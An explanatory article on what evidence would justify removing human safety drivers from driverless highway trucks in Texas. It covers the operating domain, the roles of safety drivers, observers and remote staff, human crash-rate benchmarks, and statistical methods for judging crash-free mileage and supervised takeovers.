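# Testing Driverless Highway Trucks: What Would Justify Removing the Human

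## What has to be shown before the human leaves the cab?

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that travels public roads with no person responsible for watching the road or taking over, whether or not someone is aboard. Several companies are trying to build freight businesses with these trucks, mostly on interstate highways in Texas and neighbouring states. They use Class 8 tractors, the heaviest class of road truck in the United States, to haul ordinary trailers. Aurora Innovation opened a regular driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Kodiak AI, Waabi and Volvo's autonomous-truck division hope to follow.

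Developers first run their trucks for a long time with a trained person at the wheel. Kodiak says it has hauled freight this way between Dallas and Houston since 2019 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). What would justify removing that person depends on what they were doing in the cab and how safe the truck has to be without them.

### Who is driving

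An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions. The cruise control and lane-keeping in an ordinary new car don't qualify, because a human still has to watch the road. Aurora's product, the Aurora Driver, has software that tracks what is around the truck using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A planner then chooses a path, and a control layer steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it.

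The stated conditions form the operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer has approved the system. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published just before the company's launch, describes a domain that covers public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, including highway work zones. At launch, Aurora also ruled out driverless operation in sustained winds above 25 mph. Icy roads lie outside the domain, so the company does not send trucks out in those conditions. If conditions turn bad during a trip, the truck slows down or pulls off the road.

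A truck's operating domain can shrink when the human leaves the cab. Aurora expected its trucks to drive themselves in light to medium rain during 2025. But a few weeks after the driverless service opened, a spokesperson said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) that the company had not yet validated operation in rain, so a driverless truck that encountered rain would end its trip and pull over. A safety claim therefore applies only to one system in one domain, and evidence from dry interstates does not carry over to wet ones.

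People can take part in three ways. A trained safety driver sits at the wheel during testing and must take over when the system errs. An observer rides in a driverless truck but neither drives nor supervises the driving. Remote assistance staff advise the truck but do not steer or brake it from moment to moment. Aurora says publicly that its command center staff do not take over by remote control. They can offer suggestions when the system encounters something unfamiliar, but the Aurora Driver "always retains full control over the vehicle". They can also clear a stopped truck to rejoin its route. At 65 mph, Aurora's usual cruising speed, a truck covers about 95 feet every second, so remote staff may help with a closed lane but could hardly act in time if a truck failed to brake.

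| Arrangement | Who steers and brakes | Who must notice a driving error and act |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional truck | Human driver | Human driver |
| Supervised testing | Automated driving system, until the safety driver takes over | Safety driver |
| Driverless, observer aboard | Automated driving system | Automated driving system; the observer helps once the truck has stopped |
| Driverless, empty cab | Automated driving system | Automated driving system; a crew drives out if the truck needs hands-on help |

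In the table, "responsibility" means the job being done from minute to minute. State and federal rules separately determine who is legally the driver.

Companies' job titles do not consistently match these roles. Aurora calls its safety drivers "vehicle operators". Kodiak has a "safety observer" in the cab between Dallas and Houston, but it also stresses how many deliveries its trucks complete without that person taking control. The observer can take control, then, and is effectively a safety driver. Anyone comparing two firms' announcements has to check what the person aboard is allowed to do.

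### Two jobs that end on the same day

A safety driver's obvious job is to prevent crashes. Aurora trains its operators to take the wheel when they believe an unsafe situation might develop, or when the truck does not seem to be behaving as designed. As a result, they often step in before anyone can know whether the system would have handled the situation safely.

The safety driver's less obvious job is to reveal the software's errors. Operators flag scenes for engineers to review, and the company records every takeover. Engineers can later replay the takeover in simulation to find out what the truck would have done if the human had not intervened. A good safety driver therefore helps test the software as well as prevent crashes, because someone who knows how to drive a truck is watching the road independently and notices when the software's driving differs from their own judgment.

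Both jobs end when the seat is empty. Prevention then depends on the truck detecting trouble itself and reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state required when it cannot continue safely. This works for trouble that the truck can detect, such as a burst tyre, a dirty lens or a computer that fails a health check. It helps much less when the software makes a mistake that produces no sign of a fault. If the perception software classifies a dark object in the lane as a shadow, every component is healthy and there is no fault to report, but a safety driver might have seen the object.

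The loss of the second job is easier to overlook. Aurora still detects many noteworthy events automatically and tracks signals such as the rate of hard braking, where a rise would prompt an investigation. But these methods only catch events that show up in the truck's own data. If a truck passes too close to a person it never registered, it may not brake hard or flag the event, and the first clear sign of the weakness could be a collision.

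A clean record from supervised testing is therefore evidence about the system and its safety driver together. Aurora's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) reflects this. For supervised trucks, it includes claims about how the company hires and trains operators and whether they can control the vehicle. Once the operators leave, those claims no longer apply, and claims about the truck alone have to show that it is acceptably safe.

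### Safe enough by which standard?

The most familiar standard is that driverless trucks should crash less often per mile than human drivers do on comparable roads. It is appealing because it measures what most people care about. If the trucks kill and injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until they are perfect would lead to more deaths and injuries. But crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are so rare per mile that a developer cannot rely on test driving alone to show that its trucks have fewer of them.

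Under a second standard, the truck must pose no unreasonable risk in any individual situation, such as merging, passing a work zone, losing a tyre or meeting a pedestrian at night. Whether a risk is unreasonable is a judgement that depends on how bad the outcome is, how often the situation arises, and whether the developer could reduce the danger at a tolerable cost.

A truck can meet the first standard easily and still fail the second. In an invented example, human-driven trucks on one network have 100 severe crashes over a given number of miles. In 4 of these, the truck hits a person on foot beside a broken-down car. The other 96 are crashes of all other kinds, including those caused by fatigue, distraction and speeding. A driverless fleet covering the same miles has only 40 of these other crashes, because it does not tire or look at a phone. But its software is poor at recognising people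 who are crouching or lying down, so it hits people beside broken-down cars 12 times. Severe crashes fall from 100 to 52 in total, while the danger from trucks to people beside broken-down cars triples.

The weakness in this example also arises in real testing. Aurora notes that crouching pedestrians are rarer and harder to see than standing ones, and that pedestrians lying down are rarer and harder to see still. Ordinary driving therefore supplies the least data about the hardest cases, so the company stages scenes of people lying in the road on closed tracks to collect more.

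Whether the fleet in the example should run depends largely on whether its flaw can be fixed and how long that would take. A defender of the first standard would point to the 48 severe crashes the fleet avoided and argue that each month of delay allows more such crashes. That is a serious argument if the only alternative is to leave the work to human drivers indefinitely. It is much weaker if the developer knows of the flaw and could have the trucks slow down and change lanes whenever a vehicle is stopped on the shoulder. The proper comparison is then between 52 crashes and perhaps 44, and the good average no longer excuses the 8 extra victims.

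The situation-by-situation standard is also difficult to apply, because nobody can list every situation. Aurora sorts scenarios by whether its engineers know of them and whether the truck handles them safely, and calls the unknown and unsafe group the core challenge. It gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry something as long as a windmill blade, and whose system therefore tracks such a load badly. Aurora says its own trucks have encountered this load and can handle it. Testing can shrink the unknown and unsafe group but cannot show that it is empty. Meeting this second standard also doesn't guarantee meeting the first. A truck that is slightly worse than a human in every situation might have no single unreasonable weakness and still crash more often overall.

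A third standard concerns the kind of harm a truck causes. People accept, with regret, that a driver may hit an unlit car in fog. They would be far less forgiving of a truck that ran into a stationary fire engine in clear daylight without braking, or that drove on after striking someone. Aurora has evidently considered the risk of driving on, since its trucks are supposed to detect an impact, alert remote assistance and immobilise themselves after stopping. Every truck in a fleet may also run the same software, so one bad release could cause the same crash on several highways within days, a pattern that separate human drivers seldom produce.

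A crash that any attentive human would have avoided is a reason to stop and investigate, even while the fleet's average still looks good. It is evidence of a defect whose limits the developer does not yet understand, so it should worry an engineer more than its contribution to the total suggests. The people exposed to the new danger also may not be the people the truck saves, and nobody asked for their consent. These reasons do not make the third standard, which rules out new kinds of harm, absolute. One can still object that a dead person is no worse off because the crash was of an unfamiliar type, and that such a rule could keep a life-saving truck off the road.

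Aurora claims that its trucks are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", which could mean any of these standards. Its hazard analysis, which works through causes and triggering conditions one by one, is closest to the second standard. Much of the public argument about driverless vehicles is about the first, which is one reason company evidence so often doesn't answer the public's questions.

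### How far removal has gone

On 1 May 2025 Aurora announced that its driverless service had begun. Trucking Dive named Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines as the partners. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the fleet had two trucks, both made by Paccar. An observer rode in the back on some trips.

The arrangement lasted about two weeks. On 16 May, Aurora's chief executive and co-founder, Chris Urmson, announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that Paccar had requested a person behind the wheel because some parts of the truck itself, as opposed to the system Aurora adds to it, were still prototypes. He did not identify the parts. He wrote that Aurora was confident nobody needed to sit there, but had respected the request. The observer would move to the front but not operate the vehicle. Axios' *Aurora's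 driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) described the decision as another speed bump for the company, and Insurance Journal inferred that the two firms disagreed about whether a human safeguard was needed.

That inference is plausible, because the episode is odd as Aurora describes it. A person in the driver's seat protects against a failing part only if that person is allowed to steer or brake. Aurora's spokesperson insisted that observers don't operate the truck or intervene while it runs in driverless mode, that they help it get moving again after it has pulled over, and that they could sit in any seat. Either Paccar wanted something other than a backup driver, or the companies understood the role differently. Too little is public about Paccar's reasons to say which. If Aurora's description is accurate, the trucks remained driverless throughout, and the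 step that most needed evidence was removing the safety driver in spring 2025, because the later changes involved only a passenger.

Investors took a different view. Early in 2026 Aurora planned to launch trucks without an observer in the second quarter (ABC15, 2026). It launched them on 22 July, using a second generation of vehicles, International LT tractors fitted out by the engineering firm Roush. In a note quoted by FreightWaves, a Morgan Stanley analyst called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" in proving the technology ready for commercial use. The analyst also noted that Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved running without an observer.

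Even the new trucks sometimes carry a person. Aurora's blog, quoted in Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026), says a member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips but is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". A spokeswoman told Transport Topics, in *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), that these employees are not observers. Their role is hard to distinguish from that of the 2025 observers, though the trucks no longer need an observer aboard. According to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, Urmson said on 28 October that Aurora was hauling freight for major carriers with nobody behind the wheel, and the company expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

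Kodiak removed the human earlier, but not in highway service. Since December 2024 its system has driven trucks with nobody aboard for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of west Texas and New Mexico. In September 2026 Kodiak AI (2026) reaffirmed that it would launch highway service by the end of the year, starting on the 219-mile Dallas–Houston lane. On the third-quarter earnings call in November, founder Don Burnette still gave the end of the year as the target for "trucks operating with no person in the cab", so the launch had not yet taken place (NewsBreak, *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Kodiak told The Trucker that on another new route, from Dallas to Laredo, a safety driver sits behind the wheel until the company completes its safety case (*Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*).

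Volvo works with two developers of autonomous driving systems, Aurora and the Canadian company Waabi. Volvo's factory-built autonomous trucks began hauling freight for the logistics company DSV between Aurora's Dallas and Houston terminals in May 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected a driverless rollout in the first quarter of 2027. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and Waabi were running the Dallas–Houston route in October 2026 with an observer in the driver's seat. Waabi has since begun carrying cement over highways and city streets from Dallas to a data-centre site in west Texas. It plans to go driverless in 2027, starting with Volvo trucks. The Russian-language article *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026) pointed out that Waabi has not disclosed in its published material on the cement route whether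 a safety driver is in the cab.

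## How many crash-free miles would prove that the truck is safe enough?

To show that driverless trucks crash less often than human drivers, a developer has to compare the trucks' crash rate with the human rate. Government statistics give a rough estimate of the human rate, but the trucks' rate has to come from the miles they have driven. Aurora reports that its driverless trucks had covered roughly 500,000 miles by October 2026, while a useful comparison of fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

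### How often human-driven trucks crash

In *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, breaks the national figures down by road and type of truck. It reports that trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds had 5,279 fatal crashes in 2022 over about 331 billion miles, or 1.59 per 100 million miles. The rate was 1.75 for combination trucks, which are mostly tractors pulling trailers.

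| 2022, per 100 million truck miles | All large trucks | Combination trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| Trucks in fatal crashes | 1.76 | 1.93 |
| Deaths | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Injury crashes | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| Crashes with property damage only | 115.9 | 102.1 |

The top three rows cover the same crashes. A pile-up that involves two trucks and kills three people adds one to the first row, two to the second and three to the third. The differences are modest, but they can mislead anyone who compares figures from different publications. *Large Trucks* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has the newest figures and gives a 2024 rate of 1.58 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The 2022 rate of 1.59 counts crashes, not trucks. The matching NHTSA figure for 2022 is 1.77, so the rate fell by about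 a tenth. If the number of trucks per fatal crash stayed the same, 2024 had about 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Aurora's trucks do most of their driving on interstates, where trucks have fewer fatal crashes per mile than on other roads. FMCSA counted 1,405 fatal large-truck crashes on interstates in 2022. The Federal Highway Administration's *Table VM-1* (2025) estimates that large trucks traveled 143.4 billion miles on interstates that year. That works out to 0.98 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, less than half the rate of 2.06 on all other roads.

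That figure includes box trucks and other smaller vehicles, because the interstate crash count does not separate them from tractor-trailers. Combination trucks drove 111.4 billion of the interstate miles, so their rate could not have exceeded 1.26, even if every one of the 1,405 crashes had involved one. The 2024 rate for all large trucks was probably lower than 0.98. NHTSA places 25% of that year's fatal truck crashes on interstates, and FHWA's *Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data* (2026) shows almost unchanged interstate mileage, which suggests a rate of about 0.8. The calculations below use 0.98 as the interstate benchmark because it comes from a direct count of crashes.

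The table doesn't give a separate rate for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. That rate lies somewhere between the rates in the fatal and injury rows, because "injury crash" includes everything from a bruise to a lost limb.

### What distorts the benchmark

FMCSA warns that its data do not record cause or fault. This matters because other road users often run into trucks. In 21% of the fatal two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and another type of vehicle in 2024, the front of the other vehicle hit the rear of the truck. The reverse happened in about 7%. In 6%, the truck was stopped in the road. Better software in the truck would prevent few of those last crashes, so even a truck that never made a mistake would have a fatal crash rate above zero. A developer may prefer to count only the crashes its truck caused, but it would then need a human benchmark counted the same way,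 which cannot be calculated from the federal crash data.

Removing the people from the cab also reduces deaths, even if the driving is no better. Of the 5,340 people who died in large-truck crashes in 2024, 920 were in the trucks, 560 of them in crashes that involved no other vehicle. Excluding truck occupants lowers the death rate from 1.62 to 1.34 per 100 million truck miles. The lower rate is the fairer benchmark for the danger a driverless truck poses to everyone else.

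Under-reporting hardly affects counts of fatal crashes, because the federal database aims to include every one. Injury and property-damage figures, however, are estimates from a sample of police reports. Blincoe and colleagues (2015), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010*, estimated that about 24% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. A driverless truck records nearly every contact, so if a developer compares its complete log with police-reported human crashes, its trucks will look less safe than they are.

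The mileage figures are also estimates, and a change of method can change the benchmark substantially. In 2007 FHWA revised how it estimates miles by vehicle type, and its figure for large trucks rose from 223 billion to 304 billion in a year. Fatal truck crashes fell by only 3%, but the published rate fell from 1.95 to 1.38 per 100 million miles.

The average also includes driving that a careful operator would not allow. In 2024, 4% of the large-truck drivers in fatal crashes were over the 0.08 alcohol limit for ordinary motorists, and 7% had had a licence suspended or revoked in the previous five years. It also covers driving in ice, storms and high winds, when Aurora keeps its driverless trucks parked or pulls them over. A well-run carrier that drives modern trucks on the same Texas interstates in the same weather presumably does better than 0.98, though the federal tables do not show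 by how much. A freight customer choosing between that carrier and Aurora needs to compare Aurora with the carrier's rate. If that rate were half the average, Aurora would need twice as many crash-free miles to show that it matched it.

### From a clean record to an upper bound

Suppose a truck has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, every mile carries the same risk, and one crash doesn't change the chance of another. Fatal crashes then follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events that occur at a steady rate.

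To find the chance that the truck drives m miles without a fatal crash, we can divide the distance into n short, equal stretches. If λ is the rate of fatal crashes per mile, the chance of one in each stretch is λm/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λm/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−λm).

A clean record is evidence against high values of λ, because a very dangerous truck would probably have crashed already. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

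e^(−λm) = 0.05

λm = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/m

If the true rate were higher than 3/m, the truck would have had a better than 95% chance of at least one fatal crash in m miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability that the truck's rate is below 3/m also depends on what one believed about the truck before it started driving, so the rule does not mean that this probability is 95%.

If none of Aurora's 500,000 driverless miles included a fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 3/500,000, or 600 per 100 million miles. This is about 600 times the interstate benchmark. The driverless mileage alone cannot rule out a rate that high, although nobody thinks Aurora's trucks are that dangerous.

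A human-driven fleet with a fatal crash rate at the interstate benchmark has a 99.5% chance of covering 500,000 miles without a fatal crash. A fleet ten times as dangerous has a 95% chance, and one a hundred times as dangerous has a 61% chance. Covering that distance without a fatal crash is therefore weak evidence that a driverless truck is safe.

The same formula gives the number of crash-free miles that would bring the upper bound down to each benchmark:

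| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, illustrative round figure | 1.5 | 200 million |
| Fatal crashes, all large trucks | 1.59 | 189 million |
| Fatal crashes, combination trucks | 1.75 | 171 million |
| Fatal crashes, large trucks on interstates | 0.98 | 306 million |
| Injury crashes, combination trucks | 30.1 | 10 million |
| All police-reported crashes, combination trucks | 134 | 2.2 million |

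The test takes more miles on safer roads, because the human record there is harder to match. Aurora's mileage is less than 0.2 per cent of the requirement shown in the interstate row.

Safe trucks would also often fail this test. Over 306 million interstate miles, a truck exactly as safe as the benchmark would have three fatal crashes on average. Its chance of having none, and so passing, is only 5%. A truck twice as safe as the benchmark would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. A truck that fails may therefore still be safe enough, but to show this, its developer would have to keep driving it and use a calculation that allows for crashes.

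### What one fatal crash does to the calculation

With one fatal crash on the record, the upper bound becomes the fatal crash rate at which there would have been only a 5% chance of one crash or none. Solving e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.05, where x is the expected number of crashes, gives x = 4.74, so the upper bound rises from 3/m to 4.74/m. On interstates, the mileage needed to match the benchmark rises from 306 million to 484 million miles. A second fatal crash raises it to about 640 million.

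A fatal crash within the first 500,000 miles would have been strong evidence against Aurora's trucks, although a clean record over that distance could not have been strong evidence in their favour. At the interstate benchmark, the chance of a fatal crash in that distance is about 1 in 200. If one of the trucks had been in such a crash, a statistician could have said with 95% confidence that the trucks' fatal crash rate was above 10 per 100 million miles, ten times the benchmark.

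That conclusion would depend heavily on what happened in the crash. The arithmetic is the same whether the truck drove into a stopped car or a speeding car hit it from behind. After a single crash, investigators would learn more from examining the circumstances than from the crash rate.

### RAND's three questions

RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock worked through this problem for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was human driving in the United States in 2013, which had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked three questions about how far autonomous cars would have to drive.

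| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into time by imagining 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 mph. That fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to answer the first question for deaths, 400 years for the second and 500 for the third. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars, and need other methods too.

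People quote both 5 billion and 11 billion miles as RAND's answer to the third question. The two figures differ because of statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real improvement. If a developer ignores power, the formula gives about 5 billion miles, but a car that really is 20% better would then have only an even chance of passing. The 11 billion figure comes from a table that requires an 80% chance. The larger number is the better guide for planning a test, since few companies would run a test that takes centuries if a better car had only an even chance of passing it.

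RAND's method assumes that the crash rate stays constant and that events are independent. Deaths are not fully independent, because one crash can kill several people. This matters little for trucks. FMCSA found an average of 1.12 deaths per fatal large-truck crash, and 90% of these crashes killed one person.

Answering the first question takes far less driving than answering the third because the first test only works for a vehicle much safer than a human driver, which can go a very long way without a death. A vehicle that is 20% safer will have fatal crashes at nearly the human rate, so a developer has to tell two similar counts apart. If human drivers would have 10 fatal crashes over some distance, the better vehicle should have 8, but chance alone can easily move that count by 3 in either direction. Over a longer distance, the gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation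 grows only with their square root. The difference becomes clear at about the distance where human drivers would have 124 fatal crashes and the better vehicle would have 99.

On interstates, trucks would have to drive about 12.6 billion miles to reach those numbers, which is nearly 9% of the miles that all large trucks in the country drive on interstates in a year. A truck that halved the fatal crash rate would need about 1.3 billion miles. So road miles may never confirm a small improvement, even though one would save many lives across a national fleet.

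### Counting smaller crashes

Combination trucks have about 17 times as many injury crashes as fatal ones, and about 58 times as many damage-only crashes as fatal ones. A developer that counts these more common crashes gets an answer much sooner. Ten million miles without an injury crash would bring the upper bound on its injury-crash rate down to the human rate, and Aurora could drive that far with a fairly small fleet.

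Using minor crashes to draw conclusions about deaths means assuming that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is about the same for driverless trucks as for human-driven ones. That ratio varies even among human drivers. In FMCSA's 2022 figures, combination trucks had 28% fewer injury crashes per mile than single-unit trucks, which carry their load on the same frame as the cab, but 17% more fatal crashes. Comparing only their injury crashes would therefore give the wrong answer about which type has the higher fatal crash rate. The ratio can also change quickly. Between 2019 and 2020, the injury crash rate for all American traffic fell by 7% while the fatal crash rate rose by 20%.

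Driverless trucks could depart even further from the human pattern. A truck that keeps its distance and is never distracted should have few low-speed collisions. But if it occasionally fails to recognise a stopped vehicle at 65 mph, it could still kill someone despite an excellent record on minor crashes. A low rate of minor crashes is evidence of a low rate of deaths only to the extent that the same errors cause both, and a developer would have to show that separately.

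Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most extensive data of this kind. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the taxis with human drivers in the same cities, on surface streets and not freeways. The taxis had an estimated 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 99%, which is strong evidence of an improvement, but the size of that improvement is still very uncertain. An earlier Waymo study at 7.1 million miles had enough data to detect reductions in the more common crashes, but too few serious crashes to support a conclusion about them.

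Even Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) puts the rate for all traffic at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause less than one death, on average, over the same distance, so a count of zero or one would be unremarkable. A raw count of fatal crashes would also include one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

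Insurance claims partly solve the problem of fault, because insurers pay liability claims when they hold their client responsible. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The bodily injury result rests on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. That difference is large even for such a small count, but bodily injury claims cover far more minor injuries than severe ones.

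Waymo's results make it more believable that an automated driving system can be much safer than human drivers, but they don't measure the safety of Aurora's system. The companies use different software, and a car on city streets faces different hazards from a loaded tractor-trailer on an interstate. Waymo also needed more than a hundred times Aurora's driverless mileage to get a clear result on serious injuries.

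### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything a developer knew before the first driverless mile. Aurora had years of supervised driving, track tests and simulation behind it, and it seems wasteful to discard that evidence. Bayesian methods include it. The analyst starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each possible crash rate is before the road test, and updates it as miles accumulate.

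*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much this can achieve for systems such as airliner flight controls, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing for that long is impossible, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a clean record provides little assurance when the prior is vague. Suppose that before the test every crash rate seems equally plausible. After m clean miles, the probability of another n clean miles is m/(m + n), so Aurora's record would give only an even chance of another 500,000 miles without a fatal crash. This prior is far too pessimistic for a truck, since it gives equal weight to a rate of one fatal crash per mile and a rate of one per billion. A more realistic prior gives a much higher probability, but then most of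 the confidence comes from the prior. They argued that anyone who is very confident after a test of practical length must have been nearly that confident before it, and must be able to say why.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2019) developed a more cautious form of Bayesian inference for autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. An engineer can rarely defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, but may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the truck meets a certain safety target. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

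A simplified version for trucks shows how this works. Call the interstate benchmark b and suppose the developer's target is a tenth of it, b/10. Before the road test, the developer has confidence θ that the truck meets the target. In the worst case, if the truck meets the target, it only just does so. If it misses, its rate is just above b, where it is unacceptable but still hard to tell apart from a safe truck. After m clean miles, the odds that the truck is safer than the benchmark are

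θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9bm)

Confidence that the truck is safe enough combines the developer's confidence before the road test, expressed as odds, with the evidence the test adds. To reach 95% confidence, the final odds have to be 19 to 1.

If the developer starts out 90% confident that the truck is good, it needs about 85 million clean interstate miles, a little over a quarter of what the rule of three requires. At 80% it needs about 177 million, and at 50% about 334 million, slightly more than the rule of three requires with no prior knowledge. The Bayesian calculation can require more miles because it supports a stronger claim. It gives the probability that this particular truck is good, while the rule of three is only about how often a bad truck would pass.

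For Aurora's actual mileage, the second part of the formula is about 1.004. A developer that was 90% confident before the first driverless trip would be 90.04% confident after 500,000 crash-free miles. At this stage, almost all the confidence behind a launch has to come from sources other than driverless driving.

The conclusion therefore depends on how the developer justifies its 90%. That a truck probably has a tenth of the human fatal crash rate is a strong claim, and the developer cannot base it on the same miles it uses for the update. The evidence would have to come from engineering analysis and other kinds of test, including the near misses and interventions that occur during supervised driving. A sceptic who thinks 50% is more reasonable will reach a very different conclusion from the same road record, and the calculation cannot show which starting point is right. But both sides have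 to state their starting points to do the calculation, which is a real advantage over a general appeal to years of testing.

### Which truck do the miles describe?

All these calculations assume that the same unchanging system drove every mile, but Aurora's 500,000 miles span at least two generations of truck. Developers also revise their software regularly, as they should, because each revision can fix a known weakness.

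The strict method is to restart the count whenever the software changes, but then no company would ever reach 300 million miles, and companies would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. It is more lenient to add the miles from all versions together, which assumes that each version is at least as good as the last. That is usually true but sometimes badly wrong, because a change that improves merging can make the truck worse at something else.

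Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) studied the middle course in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. The analyst carries evidence over from the old version but adds an explicit doubt about whether the new one is as good. If the analyst is 95% confident that the old version beats the benchmark, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, then in the worst case the two doubts add up, leaving only 85% confidence that the new version beats the benchmark. After several updates, little confidence may remain unless the developer tests each one thoroughly enough to keep the added doubt very small.

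The same reasoning applies after a crash. A developer may say, perhaps rightly, that it has fixed the fault and that the crash no longer counts against the current software. But if the fix changes the truck enough to discard the crash, it also weakens the developer's claim to the crash-free miles driven before the fix.

Aurora's first driverless miles came largely from repeated trips between Dallas and Houston. A thousand trips along one highway give good evidence of how the truck handles that highway's permanent features, such as a badly marked exit, but much less evidence of how it would handle an interchange in another state that it has never used.

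### A fleet could supply the miles, but only after launch

A fleet of 1,000 driverless trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, would cover 225 million miles annually. If it had no fatal crashes, it would drive enough miles to meet the rule of three for the combination-truck benchmark in about nine months and for the interstate benchmark in about sixteen.

The assumption that each truck drives 225,000 miles a year is ambitious. That is more than 600 miles every day, about four times what the average combination truck drives, according to FHWA's 2024 figures. A driverless truck could manage it, because it doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep, if loading, maintenance and weather allowed. If each truck drove the average of about 55,000 miles a year, the interstate test would take five and a half years. The 200 trucks that Aurora expected to have by the end of 2026 would need nearly seven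 years, even at 225,000 miles per truck a year.

The developer cannot collect these miles before deciding to launch, because supervised miles reflect the safety drivers' performance as well as the trucks'. Once the safety drivers have left, other road users bear whatever risk the trucks pose.

A fleet of 1,000 trucks would have about two fatal crashes a year if the trucks matched the interstate benchmark, and about eleven if they were five times as dangerous. The crash count alone would probably not be enough to detect the difference until the more dangerous fleet's third fatal crash, a little over three months in, because two crashes by then could still be bad luck. A developer can reduce that harm by starting with few trucks and expanding slowly, but then it takes longer to learn from the crash count whether the trucks are safe enough.

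## What can be learned while a human still supervises?

Before launch, a developer can gather far more road evidence from supervised driving than from driverless driving. Heavy Duty Trucking reports Kodiak's own figure of more than 3.5 million autonomous miles between Dallas and Houston since 2019, about seven times Aurora's driverless total. A safety driver was present to prevent crashes throughout those miles, so engineers can learn little about the software by counting crashes. They learn more from takeovers and from close calls in which the driver didn't take over.

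### Replaying a takeover

Waymo has described in detail how it uses takeovers as evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix, almost all with a safety driver, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph.

After a takeover, engineers start a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed, acceleration and sensor data, and let the software drive on for a few seconds as if nobody had intervened. They check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with another road user's recorded path. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because the other road users were responding to what the safety driver did. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the car behind would probably have slowed too. So where paths overlap, the engineers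 replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react. If there is still contact, they grade its severity by what the car hits, how fast and at what angle.

The replay lets a developer sort takeovers by what they prevented. Many were unnecessary because the software would have handled the situation. Others prevented a rule violation, such as crossing a solid line or following too closely, that would not have led to contact. A takeover is a critical intervention if a collision would probably have happened without it.

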